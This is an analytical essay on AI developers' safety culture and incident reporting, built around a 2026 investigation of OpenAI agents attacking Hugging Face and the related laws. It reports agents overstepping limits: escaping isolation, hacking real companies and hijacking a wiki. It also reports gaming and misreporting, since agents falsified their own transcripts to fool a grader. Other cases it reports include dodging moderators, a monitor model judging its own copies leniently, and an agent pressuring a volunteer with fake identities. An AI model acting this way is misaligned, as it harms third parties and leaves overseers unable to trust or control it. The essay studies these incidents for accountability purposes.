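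Shelving the model is better evidence of a good safety culture than any policy document, because OpenAI gave up revenue in a competitive market. How much better depends on what companies with a bad culture would have done with the same model. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so some of those companies would have shelved it for purely commercial reasons. Suppose a company with a good culture would shelve such a model 80% of the time and one with a bad culture 40% of the time. An outsider who started at even odds should then be about 67% confident that OpenAI's culture is good. If customers would never have noticed the fault, and a company with a bad culture would have shelved the model only 10% of the time, the same decision would justify about 89% confidence.

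OpenAI also gave up less than it first seemed to, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, whereas Pfizer lost torcetrapib for good. It is unclear from the public reports how the decision came about. If a mid-level researcher raised the problem and managers listened, the decision would be stronger evidence of a healthy culture. If the Safety and Security Committee insisted on the delay, it would be stronger evidence of board oversight. A dated decision record could show whether either happened.

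During 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's AGI Readiness team. Campbell testified that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work. OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company. A reorganisation like this can move safety work closer to the engineers who build the models, or it can quietly end the work. The announcement reads the same in both cases, so an auditor would learn more by finding out where each member of the old team was working a year later, how much computing power their research then received, and whether anyone who could delay a release still had to read that research.

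## The METR and Redwood investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) could break into other programs. It had intended to isolate the agents from one another and the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had done it.

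OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records in its offices and publish a report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents did and how incomplete the evidence was, which readers of the WilmerHale summary never learned. But the researchers' agreement with OpenAI mostly covered the agents and left out nearly everything OpenAI's staff did.

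### What OpenAI let the investigators ask

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they might be dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. METR had already proposed questions like the first six for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

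OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to an internal server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for studying one attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later.

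The limits on subject matter excluded even more, including any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI says that on 27 June staff linked suspicious network activity to the agents, and that the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. That decision fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered it.

The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, a record of a single agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI attested that they had missed no critical steps from the rest of that period. Yet according to OpenAI's report, agents kept deep control of the internal server from 26 June until an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, which removed that access, so the attestation may be fair. But it depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as a critical step, and nobody outside the company could check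 it.

The agreement also left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and others soon found signs that it was. The Next Web relayed a Reuters report of 4 September about DseWiki, a programmers' wiki in German. Researchers had discovered that OpenAI agents were behind over 15,000 edits there and had been using the site since May to share ways to cheat on tasks. These researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems and found the edits by searching the public web. Fortune (2026) then described similar traces on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Wijk and colleagues had heard from several OpenAI researchers that these models tended to set up improvised message boards, but could mention this only in a footnote.

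### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received roughly 200 further transcripts, plus a full copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

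The investigators then sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to publish with the data they had if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling the broader data would take much longer. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August so they could ask how it had put the existing data together.

OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a reasonable way for a security team to start, but it mostly finds more of what the team already knows about. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could match only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages and estimated that the transcript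 set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI selected every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board's location. Excluding duplicates, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

The larger set changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. On that visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would probably have included neither fact.

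OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming with a larger sample that its first set was badly incomplete, and then supplying a better one, even though the investigators had already offered to publish without it. A company trying to limit the damage would have been less likely to do that. But OpenAI was under intense public attention at the time, so its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat a problem that nobody outside the company had noticed.

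### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they tested whether the new set was complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. An AI model then searched the transcripts for the exact point where an agent wrote each one.

It found that point for 93 of the 100. For six more, it identified an agent that had probably written the message, but not the action that posted it, usually because part of that agent's transcript was missing. It could not find an author for the last one.

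From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are rough because the sample is small. With one missing author in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, and with 93 successes in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Still, these estimates are far better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI that it had handed over everything.

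Like the delivery-note check in financial auditing, this test works best when someone outside the audited company holds the starting records, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. It could in theory have removed an agent from both. However, the agents constantly read and answered each other's messages, so a removed agent would probably have left traces in other agents' transcripts. That would have made it hard to hide an important participant, though OpenAI could easily have hidden a few messages.

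The test also covers only the main message board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the internal server, but the investigators did not check this estimate carefully. Agents may also have tampered with the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had administrator access to the server by 19 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed much, but could not rule it out.

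Hugging Face was an independent source, which auditors of safety culture rarely have. It had its own logs of the attack and published its analysis in July, before either of the August reports. The investigators relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline for technical details, and its account of when it locked the agents out matched the transcripts.

### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. They did this mostly because they wrongly believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

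All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, the false output was the word "SPOOFTEST". But the true number of falsifications is probably higher than 96, because the AI model that searched for them missed some that the investigators knew about from other evidence.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a very good forgery might leave no sign in a transcript. They thought an undetected forgery was unlikely because agents would have had to progress from crude tests to near-perfect forgeries, and some of the attempts in between should have been visible. That argument depends on the searches, which had already missed some of the crude tests. A better reason for confidence is that the agents reasoned openly about tampering and showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning, so an agent planning a serious forgery would probably have written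 about it first.

Invented entries can also fool clinical trial monitors. In this case, though, the agents under investigation had worked together on ways to falsify their files, and the company that kept the files failed to notice for days.

### AI models that read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process), so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

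The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. They caught several mistakes, including an analysis that left out a large amount of data from a draft chart and another that invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. The model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked for a second analysis, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

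In *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026), Semafor's Reed Albergotti argued that the investigation was a real-world test of whether people can use AI to protect themselves from rogue AI, and that the results fell short. The investigators never caught the model lying about what it had read, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also thought a human researcher with enough time would have made far fewer errors, though no human could have covered so much material in the time available.

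Some findings depend more than others on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board is close to the result of a plain text search of the transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers depends on what the model counted as taking part. The findings about the agents' motives are the least certain, because the model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. If OpenAI had allowed it, they could have had another company's model reread a sample, which would have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own copies more leniently.

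### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. It limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about how it had trained and used its internal model.

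The report's most useful protection is a sentence at the top, which states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had insisted on secretly cutting something important, the investigators would have had to change that sentence, and readers would have known that something was wrong. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

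These terms were less restrictive than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In the 2026 investigation, OpenAI could remove facts, but the investigators could tell readers if it had done so.

Besides influencing deletions, OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. They admitted in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction.

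Future access matters more than the free credits. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such assessments, and the credits were only useful for doing the work. But an outside evaluator has very little to evaluate if no company gives it access. The investigators' interest in future access gave them a reason to soften criticism and none to exaggerate it. Their unflattering findings are therefore more believable than their praise, such as the statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

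OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the work as an "independent investigation". Critics argued that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation chose the questions and could edit the answers. They also objected to the small team, the short time and the lack of access to the main model. The investigators did reach their own conclusions from the evidence, and they stand by their answers to the seven questions despite the pressures they described. But an air accident investigator at the NTSB can ask why a Boeing factory skipped a step and publish the answer without Boeing's permission, while the METR and Redwood investigators would have needed OpenAI's permission to ask a comparable question or to publish the answer.

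### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, but also covered events before and after the attack. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts and drew on their work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not vouch for anything in it.

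The two accounts emphasize different motives for the attack. OpenAI described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The accounts partly agree, since OpenAI also described agents that kept attacking out of worry about the grader. In the sample of 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts.

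The two reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. The investigators counted two, while OpenAI counted 14. The agent may have found two first and the rest soon afterwards, but neither report explains the difference. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall story, though a joint fact-check before publication would probably have caught it.

On safety culture, the company's own report is much more informative. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as an account of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on:

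- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, responders to a security alert worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board.
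- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. So at least two groups of employees had information that the people deciding whether to restart the tests needed. Campos and colleagues warned about this kind of gap between staff and senior managers.

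OpenAI had little to gain from publishing this sequence, so it is probably true, but it doesn't show why the warnings stopped where they did. The staff may not have realised how serious the activity was, may not have known whom to tell, or may have known whom to tell but expected an unwelcome reply. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the last involves fear. OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

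OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it, because the investigation didn't cover safeguards. OpenAI said elsewhere that it had used lessons from the incident to improve a monitor's ability to spot this sort of behaviour. If this is the same system, its success on the July records is only weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of failure.

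The board's part is just as hard to judge. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was conducting its own review, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The technical report names the committee as an independent overseer but gives no example of a question its members asked or a decision they changed, so it adds little to the July announcement.

### The fuller investigation METR wanted

Around the time it began its work at OpenAI, METR called for companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thought these researchers would need, some of which OpenAI provided.

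| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete ones for 7–13 July, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
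| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a cautious response to a dangerous model, but it also prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. The investigators could describe what the agents did in one week of July, but couldn't tell whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance.

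OpenAI looked for causes in its training records and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. It suspected that training agents to work in teams had taught them to look for each other. Outsiders had no way to check this. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the August report was a good first investigation, but the full one has not yet followed.

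Even a full investigation on METR's terms would be mainly about models. METR uses "root cause" to mean how training produced the behaviour, and the staff interviews are meant to help explain that. METR did want investigators to judge whether a company's planned fixes would work. But accident investigators in other industries also ask why people let a known problem continue, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board did at Texas City. For the Hugging Face incident, that would mean finding out whom the team in May told about the message board, what reasons the on-call staff gave on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, and what they knew when they approved it.

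An outsider could probably answer much of this with the alert logs, incident tickets and staff messages from those days, which would take far less time to read than 1,300 transcripts. Some of the nine researchers may have known part of the answer, but the investigators had agreed to ask about the agents.

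## Incident reporting by AI developers

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, but California officials said the state's incident-reporting law did not require a report. To judge whether a developer reports all its serious incidents, an outsider needs to know what the law counts as serious and how hard the developer looked for incidents.

### What California counts as a serious incident

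California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

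- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
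- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three all require harm to have already happened. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to report it.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

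The public can't request these reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single violation would cost a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

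The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. A developer that doesn't search its records can therefore report nothing without missing the deadline, and searching thoroughly may give it more to report.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

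Arnold and Llerena had already explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) why the attack might not qualify. It injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply, and each of that category's conditions was open to argument. The agents had broken out of their test environment, but a lawyer could argue that they had only used every available means to solve the task. The condition about the test's purpose was probably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than provoke deception. The hardest condition to prove was that one attack on one company had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

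Evidence published later strengthens the case for reporting. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described in August look a lot like an attempt to deceive a developer and get around its monitoring. But they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk, and the Office of Emergency Services did not change its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

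This is a reasonable aim, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But the definition requires companies to establish too much in advance. A regulator wants incident reports partly to find out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it is, and under SB 53 the company has to judge both before it is required to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safeguards. They think a broad definition is manageable if the first report is brief.

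State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But New York and Illinois both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the shorter deadline won't help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York also requires the same four items in a report (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's advantage may come later, because its Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce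 rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is wider. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in another way. In the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The deadline depends on the harm:

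| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row does not require an injury, so it plausibly covers the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could still dispute this, because most of the agents ran on an internal model that it had not put on the European market. The code also calls for more than a short statement, including a root cause analysis. But the EU, like California, keeps companies' submissions confidential. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

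The code is also unusual in covering safety culture directly. Its Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", and lists examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Incentives and independence protect the people who assess those risks from pressure to take too many.
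- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy.
- It doesn't retaliate against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

Several of these indicators depend on evidence of how a signatory operates, not just on a document. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, highlighted the one about channels that staff use and managers respond to. But the indicators are examples, so a signatory can meet the measure without running a survey or showing that anyone uses its channels. The public doesn't see the evidence either way. The survey indicator also has a weakness seen at Snorre A, where workers gave favourable answers a year before a blowout.

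### What regulators had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator had published a count of AI incidents reported under these laws. California's first summary was not due until January, and New York's law was not yet in force. The European Commission could not enforce its rules until 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was about three weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports, if any, California had received.

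California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack but does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. An earlier complaint concerned a different part of the law. In February, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders could make that complaint because they could compare OpenAI's published framework with its published account of the model, but they have no such pair of documents for incidents.

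The summer's attacks have pushed California towards stricter rules. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law, although it opposed SB 1047 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

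Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, wrote that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing the report, one of them has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, an AI developer.

### Who found the 2026 incidents

The official reports are secret, so the best evidence of how well developers find and disclose incidents comes from the incidents that became public. In the main cases of summer and autumn 2026, AI models broke into or misused real systems.

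| Incident | When it happened | Who found it first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | The victim | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | From May | Outside researchers in August, though OpenAI may have known sooner | Reuters on 4 September |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic on 24 July | Anthropic on 30 July |
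| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target | January | Anthropic in August | Anthropic in September |
| Claude and an OpenAI model targeted real people during UK government tests | 25–28 July | The UK AI Security Institute on 28 July | The institute on 4 August |
| A Meta model hacked another company | Unclear | Unclear | Meta in early August |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal in mid-September |

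A company can have an excellent record of disclosing the incidents it finds and still be slow to find them. Anthropic published its first three cases within six days of finding them, but the earliest had happened in April, more than three months before the public learned of it. For the January case, the delay was about eight months.

Outsiders cannot separate Google's delay in detecting its incident from its delay in disclosing it. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, an outside cybersecurity firm, and that Google confirmed this only after the Journal's report. Google may not have known about the break-ins for most of the four months before it confirmed them, or it may have known and not disclosed them. Meta also blamed a testing partner's error for its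 incident (Cybersecurity Docket, *Meta: AI Model Hacked into Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*), but it announced the incident on its own.

Victims detect incidents less reliably than the Hugging Face case suggests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company had reached had noticed the break-in. In another case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already installed it. A record of the attack therefore existed outside Anthropic, but nobody had connected it with an AI company's test.

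Many of these discoveries also depended on one another. Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack, which led OpenAI to find its own agents. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its tests two days later. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the public might never have heard about the Claude incidents either.

Irregular also ran the tests behind the Claude incidents. A testing company that works for several developers has its own records of what their models did, which makes it a useful second source for a regulator. But the developers are its customers, so a regulator would probably have to demand the records.

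### What OpenAI had not disclosed

The takeover of DseWiki, a German programmers' site, is the clearest example of an incident that a developer left for others to reveal. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes pages about evading OpenAI's safeguards. When the wiki's volunteer moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent worked out that they were working alphabetically and chose a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

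The Next Web wrote that nothing in OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the edits. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Some of OpenAI's investigators also wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity.

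OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack nine days before the Reuters story. That report revealed more victims, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as Axios noted. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki by then and left it out. OpenAI first said it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks*). It later acknowledged a "misalignment incident", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*.

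Within days, researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to twelve more websites. Fortune reported that the agents had exchanged over 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their database queries and someone's access key in a public log. Most of this was fairly harmless, but OpenAI's public account did not mention it.

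### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's July announcement contained two errors, which the company corrected in a longer assessment in September. First, the announcement undercounted the incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs, but the agent missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

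The second error concerned the cause. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models had been told that they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the PyPI case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from midway points in the transcript, with added signs that the systems were real. The model more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

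Both errors in the first account favoured Anthropic. A rushed report by the company involved may often favour that company without any dishonesty, because the people writing it want the charitable explanation to be true. SB 53 makes corrections optional, so a company could file a report like the July version and never correct it.

Publishing the September version is good evidence about Anthropic's culture, since a company that wanted to protect its image could have kept the January incident private. The evidence would be stronger if METR had not been about to receive the transcripts, because it might have found the incident anyway. The prospect of an outside check seems to have improved Anthropic's own count before METR did any work.

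The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. Even this deception would probably not count as an incident under SB 53, because it was aimed at the volunteer rather than the company that made the agent.

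AISI noticed the incident only because its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during a test. AISI has no model to sell, and it published within a week, but it still had to go back through its earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Why more reports can mean a safer company

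The number of incidents reported at an AI developer depends on how many occur and on what share of them people notice and report, so outsiders may mistake a sharp rise in reports for a decline in safety. Suppose a company has 100 incidents one year and its staff report 20% of them. The next year it has 60 incidents and staff report 50%. The number of reports rises from 20 to 30, although the number of incidents fell by 40%.

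Evidence from hospitals suggests that a high number of reported incidents can reflect openness about mistakes. In a study published in 1996, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-run nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but across eight hospital units she found more recorded errors in those with better leadership. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly in those with more recorded errors. In the units with few recorded errors, staff feared being blamed. Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar pattern across English hospitals in 2009. Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have a better safety culture according to staff surveys, but reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates.

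A company with a rising incident count can say that its staff are reporting more of what happens, but this is sometimes wrong. Between 2009 and 2010, recorded cases of US air traffic controllers letting aircraft get too close together rose by 53%. The FAA said that a new no-blame reporting scheme had encouraged controllers to come forward. In 2013, the Transportation Department's inspector general checked this explanation using data from the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where computers had detected such errors automatically for years. The count there had risen by 39%, so much of the increase was probably real.

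An AI developer could make the same comparison by automatically counting each time a test machine reaches the public internet, using the same rule every year. If staff reports double while that count stays flat, people are probably reporting more of what they see. If both double, the underlying problem is probably growing. The developer would also need to publish how many tests it ran, as AISI did. AISI's agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures allow a rough comparison between the models, which a list of incidents alone would not.

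### Estimating what is missing from a log

An auditor could use a method called capture-recapture on a company's incident log to estimate how many incidents occurred, including any missing from the log. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the log holds 40 incidents. Outside researchers, working without the log, have compiled their own list of 12, and 6 of those are also in the log. The log therefore contains half of the incidents that the researchers found. If their list is a fair sample of all incidents, the log contains about half of those too:

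estimated total = 40 × 12 / 6 = 80

Together, the two lists name 46 different incidents (40 + 12 − 6), so about 34 are on neither. The method is appealing because it estimates how many incidents no one has a record of.

The estimate is rough when the lists are short. With 6 matches out of 12, the log could easily contain anywhere from 21% to 79% of all incidents, which would put the total between about 51 and 190. An auditor could still conclude that the log was missing a substantial number of incidents.

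The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in the log is no more or less likely than any other to be on the outside list. This is rarely true. A dramatic attack on a well-known company will probably appear on both lists, while a quiet one will probably appear on neither. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too low and the log looks more complete than it is.

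The error can be large. For example, there might be 10 dramatic incidents, of which the log includes 80% and the researchers find 60%, and 200 quiet ones, of which the log includes 16% and the researchers find 3%. On average, the log would then contain 40 incidents and the outside list 12, with about 6 on both, as before. But the true total would be 210, so the log would be 19% complete instead of 50%.

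The estimate will be too high if the lists tend to catch different incidents. For example, a company's log may cover mainly its internal tests, while outside researchers search public websites, so few incidents would appear on both lists. The method also can't count incidents that leave no trace outside the company, because the researchers have no chance of finding them.

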